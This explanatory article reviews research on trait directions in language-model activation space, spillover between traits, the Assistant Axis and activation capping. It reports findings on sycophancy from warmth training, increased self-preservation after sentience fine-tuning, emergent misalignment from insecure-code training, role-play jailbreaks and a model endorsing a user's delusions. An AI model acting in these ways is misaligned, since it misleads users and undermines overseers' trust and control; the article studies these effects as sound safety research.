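# Shared axes in language model persona space and correlated trait shifts

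## How trait directions, principal components and spillover are related

A chat model has traits, such as warmth, caution and frankness, that stay fairly stable across conversations. When developers deliberately adjust one trait, others often change too, an unintended effect called spillover. One proposed explanation is geometric. Each trait corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity, and many of these directions point partly the same way, so shifting the activity along one also shifts it along the others. It is still unclear whether this overlap is the main reason traits change together.

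Warmth training is a well-measured case of spillover. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on 3,667 chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve the meaning and facts. Across four sets of questions, the warm models' chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. The training had therefore also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. Three of the models were trained the same way on replies rewritten to sound cold. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and in some conditions fell by as much as 13, so the extra training alone is unlikely to explain the warm models' errors.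 The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a good explanation of spillover has to account for why sycophancy changed and refusal did not.

### Directions in activation space

While a language model processes text, each layer holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model often used in this research, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer. They form a vector in a 3,584-dimensional space, which the layers update one after another in the residual stream. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the standard picture, in which meaningful features correspond to directions in this space. On this view, the projection of the activation vector onto a direction measures how strongly the model is representing that feature at that moment. For a direction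 $u$ of length one, the projection of a vector $h$ is the inner product $h \cdot u$, computed by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

The inner product of two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point opposite ways. In a space this large, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and their cosine has a typical size of one over the square root of the number of dimensions, about 0.017 for the Qwen model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar values for a related model, in which random directions had cosines of 0 ± 0.02 with a direction learned from data. A cosine of 0.4 between two trait directions is therefore not due to chance, but its cause can't be determined from the cosine alone.

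Most researchers find the direction for a trait by contrast. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual recipe. Collect a set $S^+$ of responses that show the trait and a set $S^-$ of responses that do not, average the activations $a$ within each set, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_j$$

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) did this for 385 traits, each a scale between two opposite poles. For the scale from joyful to miserable, they told Qwen to play a fictional character known for one pole or the other, in situations where joyful and miserable people would act differently. Ten situations, five characters and three answers for each combination gave 150 responses per pole. A second model scored each response from 0 to 100, and they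 kept only the clear cases (above 70 or below 30). They averaged the layer 20 activations over each response, then over each pole, and took the difference between the two pole averages.

Subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as the topic, but keeps every difference between them, including differences unrelated to the trait. If the miserable answers were shorter, the vector would also partly encode brevity. The extraction method also strongly affects how much two directions overlap. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for four values from one model and one set of 1,255 questions about climate. The directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another when extracted with contrast methods, but below 0.20 when taken from simple classifiers trained to detect the same values. Cosines from different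 studies are therefore not directly comparable.

Steering adds a trait direction $v$ to the model's activations $h$ while it writes, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In Lambert's illustration with a direction for "evil", a strength of 0.5 makes the model's advice slightly less ethical, 1.5 brings suggestions of manipulation and deception, and 2.5 brings extreme content delivered with apparent enthusiasm. A negative strength suppresses the trait.

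Fine-tuning, which Ibrahim and colleagues used, is the other way to edit a trait. It trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes the model's weights. Companies use it to shape their products' personalities, and Lambert reports that it holds up better than an instruction in the prompt. Developers don't choose a direction when they fine-tune, but they can find the direction that training took by running the same text through the model before and after training and subtracting the average activations. The geometric explanation can therefore cover both kinds of edit.

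*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) defines the spillover from trait A to trait B, $S(A \to B)$, as the change in a model's score for B on the same test questions before and after A is raised. A judge model assigns the scores, which are measured in standard deviations. Over 237 successful runs, covering 24 traits and three models, the untargeted traits moved about a quarter as far as the target did. Some pairs showed much more spillover. For example, fine-tuning models to claim sentience raised their tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Hunter and colleagues caution that text written to show one trait nearly always carries cues about others, so some spillover may come from the training examples rather than the geometry of the model.

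Steering also causes spillover. *PERSONA* (2026) added only a vector for "nervous" and tracked a score for "careless", whose vector had a correlation of 0.60 with the first. Carelessness rose by 18% as much as nervousness did. These two figures need not match, because the correlation between vectors describes their geometry at one layer, while spillover is a change in what the model writes. Later layers transform the edit in ways that no inner product captures, and a judge's scores need not rise in proportion to a projection.

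### Splitting an overlap into a shared and a residual part

Principal-component analysis can show whether the directions for a few hundred traits spread evenly through the space or cluster along a few lines. It first subtracts the average $\bar{v}$ from each trait vector $v_i$, which affects what the components mean. The first principal component is then the unit vector $u$ with the largest sum of squared projections, $\sum_i \left(u \cdot (v_i - \bar{v})\right)^2$. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all earlier ones, until no variation is left. Dividing a component's sum by the total for all components gives its share of the variance. A shared axis is a component on which many trait directions have a sizeable projection.

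Suppose $u$ is such an axis, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the directions of two traits, both of length one. Each splits into a piece along $u$ and a piece at right angles to it:

$$v_A = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;r_A, \qquad v_B = b\,u + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;r_B$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the projections of the two traits onto the axis, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are unit vectors perpendicular to it. When one multiplies the two expressions, the cross terms vanish because $u$ is perpendicular to both remainders, which leaves

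$$v_A \cdot v_B = ab + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-b^2}\;(r_A \cdot r_B)$$

The product $ab$ is the shared part of the overlap, which comes from the axis. Everything after the plus sign is the residual part. With several perpendicular axes, the shared part is the sum of one such product per axis.

Suppose $v_A = 0.6u + 0.8r_A$ and $v_B = 0.5u + 0.866r_B$, with $r_A \cdot r_B = 0.2$. The shared part of their cosine is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the residual part is 0.8 × 0.866 × 0.2, or about 0.14. The cosine between the traits is therefore about 0.44. Most of it (68%) comes from the shared axis $u$, even though $u$ accounts for only 36% of the squared length of $v_A$ and 25% of that of $v_B$.

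Removing $u$ from $v_A$ and rescaling the remainder to length one gives a new edit, $r_A$, whose overlap with $v_B$ is 0.866 × 0.2, or 0.17. The new edit also pushes less on trait A, since its projection onto the original $v_A$ is 0.8. Increasing its strength by a quarter restores the full push on trait A and raises the overlap with $v_B$ to 0.22. For the same push on trait A, removing the axis therefore halves the geometric spillover in this example.

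Removing $u$ will not always reduce spillover. If trait B had a projection of −0.5 on the axis and the other figures were unchanged, the shared part would be −0.30 and the cosine −0.16. Removing $u$ would then leave an overlap of +0.17, so the spillover would be about as large as before but in the opposite direction.

The formula holds for any unit vector $u$, so a large shared part proves nothing by itself. For example, setting $u$ equal to $v_B$ makes 100% of the overlap "shared". The split is informative only when the researcher derives the axis from data other than the pair being compared, ideally from the directions of many other traits, and fixes it before looking at that pair.

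### Three claims and the test each one needs

The idea that shared axes cause spillover combines three claims, and evidence for a weaker claim does not support a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that a few axes carry much of the variance among trait directions. Principal-component analysis tests this directly, and early results look favourable. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, covered 70% of the variance among several hundred role vectors, which are a model's average activations while it plays characters such as a bard or a consultant. Such a figure needs a baseline, because any finite set of vectors clusters a little by chance and a list full of near-synonyms clusters a lot. The analysis should therefore include shuffled or simulated directions and a second, independently written list of traits. It also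 has to rule out a generic component that the extraction method adds to every vector, whatever the trait.

A stronger claim is that an edit's projection onto the shared axes predicts which other traits will move, and in which direction. Testing this requires a full table of how steering each behaviour affects the others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built such a table for each of three models. They steered about fifty behaviours one at a time, at five strengths each, had a judge model score every output on 67 behaviours, and took the slope of score against strength as the effect. A fair test then holds out some behaviours, predicts their effects from geometry alone and compares the predictions with the measurements. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, made a smaller comparison using seven behaviours in four models, checking the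 cosine between each pair of behaviour directions against the change that steering one behaviour caused in the other.

A geometric forecast should also be judged by how much it improves on a baseline that ignores trait A. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned copies of their models on data meant to encourage no trait in particular, and the traits still shifted. If trait B tends to move in the same direction under almost any training, that baseline will already be quite accurate.

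The product $ab$ is the same whichever trait one edits, so the shared part always predicts the same sign of spillover in both directions. But among pairs where both effects were statistically significant, Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A single product of projections can't give both results, at least if the same vector is used to steer a trait and to measure it. That assumption may not hold, since Pan and colleagues found cosines of only 0.01 to 0.09 between their directions for detecting a value and their directions for steering towards it.

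The strongest claim is that removing the shared projection from an edit eliminates most of the spillover while the target trait still moves. Both effects need to be measured, because an edit that does nothing also has no spillover. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) made its five personality directions orthogonal, which reduced the dependencies between traits but also substantially weakened steering. That is a harsher operation than removing a single axis, but it shows why a drop in spillover means little unless the target trait moves by the same amount with and without the shared projection.

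One can remove the axis from the edit, as in the worked example, or from the model's own activations by applying $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u$ at every layer, so that later computations cannot use it. The formula comes from *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), where it reduced an unwanted behaviour from 21 of 50 responses to 9, while deleting a random direction reduced it only to 19. Pan and colleagues instead recompute the steering strengths from the Gram matrix, the table of all the cosines.

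Removing that random direction is a common but weak control. The direction is nearly perpendicular to everything of interest, so removing it from an edit changes almost nothing, and any real axis will look important by comparison. A stricter control removes a direction that has the same projection on $v_A$ as the shared axis, 0.6 in the example, but is otherwise random, so it removes just as much of the edit. The table applies both controls to the worked example, with every edit rescaled to length one.

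| What is removed from $v_A$ | Push along trait A | Push along trait B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| A random direction | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| A random direction of matched size | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| The shared axis $u$ | 0.80 | 0.17 |

In the last two rows, both edits lose the same amount of their effect on the target trait, but only removing $u$ reduces spillover by more than that loss explains.

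A control also needs a batch of random directions, because a single one can have a sizable effect. Ong and colleagues found that steering along random directions changed their scores by only about 0.007 points, against 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. Raj used two further controls that would also suit removal experiments: a direction extracted from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and a direction matched to the real one by how much it disturbs the model's output on unrelated material.

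Researchers who accept that traits are coupled disagree about the cause, and hold three main views. The first, which draws on Lu and colleagues, is that the main shared axis is likeness to the trained assistant, and an edit shifts other traits by moving the model towards or away from its default character. The second is that the main axes separate good traits from bad. This view is supported by Geng and colleagues, whose two dominant axes match the social and intellectual good–bad dimensions that psychologists find in people's impressions of one another. The third is that traits can be coupled without any shared direction. Yap (2026) suggests this in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, where five steering vectors all acted mainly on how independently the model behaved, although two of them had a cosine of just −0.017.

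## The view that the main shared axis is likeness to the trained assistant

Companies train a chat model to play a helpful and harmless assistant before releasing it. The first view of spillover is that the characters a model can play differ mainly in how much they resemble this assistant, so an edit to almost any trait also makes the model more or less like the assistant. The main evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who compared hundreds of characters in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

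### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues compiled a list of 275 roles with help from another model, Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from ordinary occupations, such as editor, to an oracle and a hive. Each role had five system prompts (standing instructions that set how a model behaves). The researchers asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They collected another 1,200 from each model answering as itself, under neutral instructions or none.

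A second model then judged whether each response was fully in character, kept a few attributes of the role while still identifying as an AI, or ignored the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the responses that ignored the role and averaged the activations of the other two groups separately, keeping only averages of at least ten responses. A role such as "robot" could therefore yield two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play. This left 377 to 463 role vectors per model, all from the middle layer.

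They subtracted the mean of these vectors and ran principal-component analysis on what remained. Explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona space components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text.

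The first component has bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. Lu and colleagues calculated each role's cosine with this component in each model, and the values correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. The models agree less on later components. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective characters such as a swarm to individual ones such as a teenager (correlation 0.89), but Gemma's second component is different. The third component varies even more between models.

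Lu and colleagues then located the default assistant in this space. They scaled each component so that the two most extreme roles marked 0 and 1, and projected the model's ordinary activations onto it. The default assistant lay 0.03 from one end of the first component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the other nine components in the top ten. This is good evidence for their reading, because they found the components from the role vectors alone and added the default assistant afterwards. However, the analysis mixed full role-play with partial role-play, in which the model still calls itself an AI. This choice favours the result because it puts some variation in assistant-likeness into the data.

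The experiments used a more direct measure, the Assistant Axis, which is the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean of the fully in-character role vectors. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle one. The two directions are therefore related but far from identical. At a cosine of 0.71, the lower bound for the middle layer, only about half of the axis's squared length lies along the first component (0.71² ≈ 0.5).

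In a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest, and the default assistant was not at either end. Lu and colleagues recommend the direct contrast because the first component may represent something else in another model. They call the axis the leading component of persona space in their January 2026 abstract, but describe it only as an axis in activation space in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

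A role bundles many traits, so repeating the analysis with single traits gives more direct evidence about spillover. For each of 240 traits, the researchers compared 2,400 responses given under instructions to show the trait with 2,400 given under instructions to avoid it. It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and 7 in Llama. The first component was again similar across models, with correlations above 0.81. It separates calm, methodical and conscientious from edgy and mercurial in Gemma and Qwen, and diplomatic and supportive from flippant, petty and bitter in Llama.

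Lu and colleagues again read this as likeness to the assistant, since developers want an assistant to be conscientious and not petty. But people in general think better of conscientiousness than of pettiness, so an axis of good and bad traits, such as the warmth and competence axes that psychologists use, would produce much the same list. The roles are less ambiguous evidence, because a bard and a consultant sit at opposite ends of the axis even though a bard is no worse a person than a consultant.

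### Steering and capping along the axis

Lu and colleagues steered each model along the Assistant Axis to test whether the model uses it, since a pattern among vectors does not show this. They began with 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually play while still describing themselves as an AI. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to stop describing themselves this way. Qwen invented birthplaces and years of work experience, Gemma preferred non-human names, and Llama did both about equally. At high steering strengths, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose regardless of the role.

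The adversarial test used 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by asking the model to play a character who would give them. These prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for harmful questions asked plainly. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers significantly. The models mostly still engaged with the question but turned it towards something harmless, and refusals rose only slightly in some models. Steering away from the assistant increased harmful answers slightly.

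Constant steering can degrade a model's other abilities, so the researchers also developed activation capping, which acts only when a model strays. For an activation vector $h$, an axis $v$ of length one and a threshold $\tau$, it applies

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of $h$ onto the axis. If the projection is above the threshold, the minimum is zero and nothing happens. If the threshold is 10 and the projection is 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds $6v$ and brings the projection up to exactly 10. Despite the name, the operation sets a floor on assistant-likeness. Everything at right angles to the axis stays as it was.

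Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections in their recorded responses, roughly where the average assistant response falls. They needed to cap several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. Harmful responses to the adversarial prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which ran one of the two fellowship programmes behind the work, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same evaluations they report, which tends to make results look better. Even so, roughly halving harmful responses by setting a floor along a single direction is a large effect. Capping along the first principal component reduced harmful responses less, so the direct contrast seems to contain something useful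 that the component lacks.

The study's closest evidence of spillover comes from long simulated conversations. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the nature of AI, moved all three models away from it. In one of these, Qwen gradually came to endorse a user's delusions about having discovered a new kind of mind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on, Qwen hedged and encouraged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another conversation, Llama with capping stopped encouraging a user's isolation and suggested contact with other people. Capping targets neither flattery nor dependence, yet both changed, as one would expect if several traits depend on a common axis. However, these examples are hand-picked, and Lu and colleagues give no rates for the individual traits.

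In these conversations, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. Anyone measuring spillover therefore needs to ask the edited and unedited models the same questions, or a difference in topic could be mistaken for a difference in character.

### What the view predicts for trait edits

If the shared axis $u$ is assistant-likeness, with the assistant at the positive end, the product $ab$ of two traits' projections predicts how changing one trait will shift the other. In Qwen, transparent, grounded and flexible are among the traits near the assistant end, and enigmatic, subversive and dramatic are among those near the other end. Making Qwen more dramatic should therefore also make it more subversive and less transparent, even if the training examples contain nothing subversive or opaque. A trait orthogonal to the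 axis should not change.

If this one axis accounted for all the spillover, every edit would produce the same changes in other traits, scaled by how far the edit moves the model along the axis. An edit with a projection of −0.4 would have exactly twice the side effects of one with −0.2, and an edit with +0.4 would have the opposite side effects to the one with −0.4. Real results will be messier, but they should come fairly close to this pattern if the view is right.

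Warmth illustrates why the projections need to be measured rather than guessed. Supportive, patient and generous are among the traits most similar to Llama's default assistant, which suggests that training for warmth would move Llama towards the assistant end of the axis. But emotionally intimate conversations move Llama away from that end. In Ibrahim and colleagues' models, refusals of harmful requests stayed about the same after warmth training, though one might expect them to change if the training had moved the models far in either direction. Either the models barely moved, or the axis matters less for plain requests than for adversarial role-play.

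In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), fine-tuning a model on advice from humans moved it about half a standard deviation away from the assistant end, while a comparison fine-tune moved it by only 0.06. Fine-tuning on human advice also raised the model's projections on several trait directions, by 2.4 standard deviations for impoliteness, 2.1 for apathy, 1.6 for humour and 1.5 for evil. The directions of these shifts fit the view well.

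The sizes of the shifts fit this view less well. If a model moved half a standard deviation along the Assistant Axis and in no other direction, any other trait should shift by at most about half a standard deviation, and by less if the trait lines up only partly with the axis. This assumes that the units are comparable and that movement along the axis is unrelated to movement at right angles to it. If so, most of the rise in impoliteness and apathy came from something other than movement along the axis. Human advice may be blunter than a chatbot's, in which case the model learned bluntness directly from the examples.

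On this view, a trait edit moves the model along the axis, and that movement changes other traits. Lu and colleagues provide good evidence for the second step by steering along the axis itself. They do not raise one trait and measure another, so they leave open how far ordinary trait edits move the model along the axis and what share of the edits' side effects this movement explains.

### Why characters would come as packages

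*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect such an axis. A language model first learns to predict a large body of text, much of it written by or about people. To continue a story about two colleagues competing for a job, the model has to keep track of what each wants and believes, so it learns to simulate many characters. Post-training, which is later training on conversations between a user and an assistant, then refines one of these characters, and users mostly interact with that one.

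The formal statement of *the persona selection model* describes this as updating on evidence. The model starts with a distribution over the characters the assistant might be. Each training example, with input $x$ and output $y$, raises the weight of characters who would have answered $x$ with $y$ and lowers the weight of the others. In symbols, for a character $c$,

$$P(c \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

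Traits shift together because each character has a set of traits that go together. Training a model to write insecure code without telling the user can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what kind of person would slip security flaws into someone's code. A competent and ethical assistant is unlikely to do so, but a malicious, subversive or sarcastic person might. The table shows a single update, using invented numbers and only three candidate characters.

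| Character | Weight before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and ethical | 96% | 1% | 39% |
| Malicious | 2% | 50% | 41% |
| Sarcastic | 2% | 25% | 20% |

Malice and sarcasm both rise, although nobody trained for either. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a security class, all three characters would have written it at similar rates and the weights would hardly have moved. Experiments support this, since the broad misalignment does not appear when researchers add such a request to the same training examples. The spillover from an edit therefore depends on what the training examples imply about the speaker as well as on the behaviour they contain. Marks and colleagues consider the updating a useful picture but think the evidence does not support a strict version, in which fine-tuning does nothing else.

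On this account, the Assistant Axis should exist before post-training, because post-training only picks out a region of an existing space. Lu and colleagues tested this with the base version of Gemma, which has had no post-training. They ran it on responses written by the post-trained Gemma and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals, and the default assistant again fell at one end of the first component. The test shows that the base model can tell these characters apart in the same way when it reads their responses. It doesn't show how the base model would play them, because the post-trained model wrote the text.

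Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models, added it to the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1, and had them complete openings in which a speaker describes a job or personality. Steering towards the assistant produced more therapists and consultants, fewer speakers with a religious purpose, and more descriptions such as friendly and helpful. The assistant thus seems to inherit much from helpful humans in the training text and to acquire the idea of being an AI later. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions appear very early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. The main exception was evil in the Apertus model, where directions from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

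If the assistant is one character among many, it should also pick up habits more readily from characters who resemble it. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 8,000 stories, half about one type of character and half about a rival type, each with its own arbitrary marker behaviour. The model's assistant took on the marker of the helpful, assistant-like character more often, but it still showed the marker of a dismissive character in about 10% of responses and that of a character seeking help in about 20%. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive shifted it towards the dismissive character's marker.

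All this supports the idea that traits come in groups, but it does not show that assistant-likeness is the main difference between those groups. In one of Marks and colleagues' examples, a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States has 38 states. The natural explanation is that old-fashioned names suggest an old-fashioned speaker. Being from another century is not obviously a matter of being more or less like an assistant, so characters could explain the spillover even where the Assistant Axis does not. Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain, and some spillover does not seem to fit their account at all.

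### Distance from the assistant does not give a direction

The most serious problem for the view is that position on the axis explains only a minority of the differences between characters in how often they give harmful answers. In their own study, Lu and colleagues prompted the models to play each of the 275 roles, measured where the first response fell on the axis, and then asked a harmful question. Position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance. For instance, an angel and a demon lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

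Responses at the assistant end, by contrast, were very rarely harmful. The axis therefore seems to measure how far the model has moved from its usual character, and with that how much scope there is for bad behaviour, but not which character the model moves towards. This is a real weakness for predicting spillover, because a developer wants to know whether an edit will make the model more cruel or more kind, and distance from the assistant cannot distinguish a move towards the angel from a move towards the demon.

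A second axis might describe how a model changes as it becomes less like the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin interpret the work on emergent misalignment as revealing a second privileged character, usually described as evil, which keeps returning without anyone prompting for it. If they are right, a model that becomes less like the assistant tends toward at least one particular character.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* directly tests whether models reach that character simply by moving backwards along the Assistant Axis. The researchers identified a small set of directions involved in emergent misalignment and blocked them throughout fine-tuning, so that training could not use them. Broad misalignment did not develop, whereas 27.5% of responses were still misaligned when they blocked a random set of the same size. The blocked directions overlapped with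 the assistant direction (mean cosine 0.565), and the protection might have come from that overlap, so they removed the overlapping part and blocked only the rest. Misalignment was still 0.0%.

Blocking directions at right angles to the assistant direction was enough to stop one of the best-known cases of spillover. The experiment does not rule out that blocking the assistant direction alone would also have helped, but it is evidence against the strong form of the view, which holds that other traits shift mainly because the model moves along the assistant axis.

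Likeness to the assistant may not be a single quantity. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many narrow features, to look for features that bring out the assistant's typical traits when amplified. On average, these were active 81.8% of the time when the model answered as the assistant and 56.6% of the time when it played someone else. Every character had at least one that was almost always active. The character closest to the assistant in tone and subject was Jane, a caring figure, but the core assistant features were strongest in a robot. A single score for each character would hide the fact that Jane and the robot resemble the assistant in different ways.

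### The axis in 31 languages

Lu and colleagues worked only in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen 3 32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Its English axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the original, so the smaller sample changed the axis little. Across the other 30 languages, the cosine with English averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

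Noise explains little of this. Two separate English runs agreed at 0.969, and two Swahili runs at 0.886. Correcting for noise, by dividing the observed cosine by the square root of the product of those two figures, raises Swahili's only from 0.378 to about 0.41.

The axis resembles the English one most in languages with a lot of text on the web. Its cosine with the English axis averaged 0.846 for languages with more than 1% of web pages and 0.577 for those with less than 0.1%. Across all the languages, the rank correlation between share of web pages and cosine was 0.774. Gemma and Llama showed the same trend, though it was weaker in Llama. Chinese is an exception, with plenty of text but a cosine of only 0.62, even though its default assistant was further from the role-played characters than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may include an element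 of rule-following that the English one lacks, but they could not check this without access to the training data. They also relied on machine translation that native speakers had not reviewed.

A cap calibrated in English would therefore intervene constantly in all 30 other languages, where the model's ordinary, unprovoked state already lies below the English threshold. If assistant-likeness also carries side effects from one trait to another, a forecast of those effects based on the English axis should be fairly good in Spanish but poor in Swahili.

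However, the languages' own axes differed from the English one much less in their effects on behaviour than in their directions. Yoo and colleagues steered the model during adversarial role-play in nine languages, along either the language's own axis or the English one. When they steered away from the assistant, the language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than the English axis. Strong steering towards the assistant worked about equally well with either axis. An axis can therefore have a low cosine with the English one and still have a similar effect on what the model writes.

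## The view that the main shared axes separate good traits from bad

People who learn that a stranger is kind tend to assume the stranger is also honest and cheerful, since all three are good qualities. According to the second view of spillover, language models have picked up this habit from human writing. A model's trait directions would then line up largely by how good or bad each trait is, and an edit that makes the model worse in one respect would tend to make it worse in others.

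### Good and bad in human ratings

The idea goes back to the 1950s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold and ugly–beautiful. According to *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), this research found that three dimensions captured most of the information in ratings of hundreds of words on dozens of scales: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The same three appeared in many countries.

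Judgements of people have a similar structure. Rosenberg and colleagues (1968) asked which trait words people consider alike. As Geng and colleagues recount, the answers fell along two axes, one running from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. Psychologists now usually call them warmth and competence. Two axes differ from a single good–bad axis because they allow for a person who is kind but foolish. Making a model kinder should also make it more competent if it has a single good–bad axis, but should leave its competence about the same if warmth and competence are independent.

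Such patterns may reflect the raters more than the people they rate. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that when officers rated their men on separate qualities, such as physique, intelligence and character, the scores were too closely correlated to be believable. An officer's overall impression of a man seemed to influence every score, which Thorndike called the halo effect.

Psychologists have a related dispute about the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to negative emotion). In questionnaires, people rated near the desirable end of one trait tend to be rated near the desirable end of the others. Some researchers take this correlation as evidence of a real general factor of personality, something like social effectiveness. Others think it mostly reflects how flattering the descriptions are, and point out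 that it shrinks considerably when different people rate different traits.

It may not matter who is right for the geometry of a language model, because the model learns from what people write about each other, including the halo effect. But the halo effect is a concern for measurements of spillover, because most rely on a judge model's scores. If the judge scores a pleasant answer higher on every good trait, an edit to one trait will appear to have changed several. Using separate judges for separate traits, without showing them each other's scores, would not solve this if all the judges share the same bias.

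### An evaluative axis in word vectors

Kozlowski and colleagues looked for Osgood's dimensions in embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words before it processes them in context. They used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, each defined by ten pairs of opposites. They compared the positions of 301 words on these scales with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales.

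Three principal components covered 40% to 55% of the variance, whereas any three would cover about 11% if the 28 scales were unrelated. Bad–good had the highest loading on the first component in every size of Gemma. The second component was closer to vibrancy than to potency, and blank–colourful and bland–savoury loaded highest on it. The third was roughly activity.

The researchers also tested whether this overlap affects what the model writes. They moved a word's vector along one scale, then asked the model to choose between the two opposites that define another scale. For example, moving "winter" towards beautiful also made the model more likely to call it kind. These side effects grew with the cosine between the two scales, and reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

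The view predicts this kind of spillover, but here it affects the model's evaluation of a word, not the model's own character. The spillover also depends on the whole cosine, which includes the residual part as well as the part from the evaluative axis. The overlap seems hard to remove cleanly. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation that makes the scales more independent, the match with human ratings fell by about 20%, which suggests that being good is part of what people mean by "kind".

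### 385 traits in one model

Geng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about character traits. Their human data come from an online quiz in which about 3.4 million anonymous volunteers rated fictional characters, for instance on how cowardly or brave they are. Geng and colleagues correlated every pair of traits across these ratings, treating two traits as close if characters who score high on one also score high on the other. They then compared these correlations with those between the trait vectors they had extracted from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct.

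The two tables had a correlation of 0.77 across all 73,920 pairs of the 385 traits. Near-synonyms could inflate this figure, because any model that has learned that two words mean the same thing will place them together. When the researchers grouped traits that humans treat as almost interchangeable and dropped every pair within a group, the correlation was still 0.71. Tables built from two random halves of the volunteers agreed at 0.998, so the human table is very reliable.

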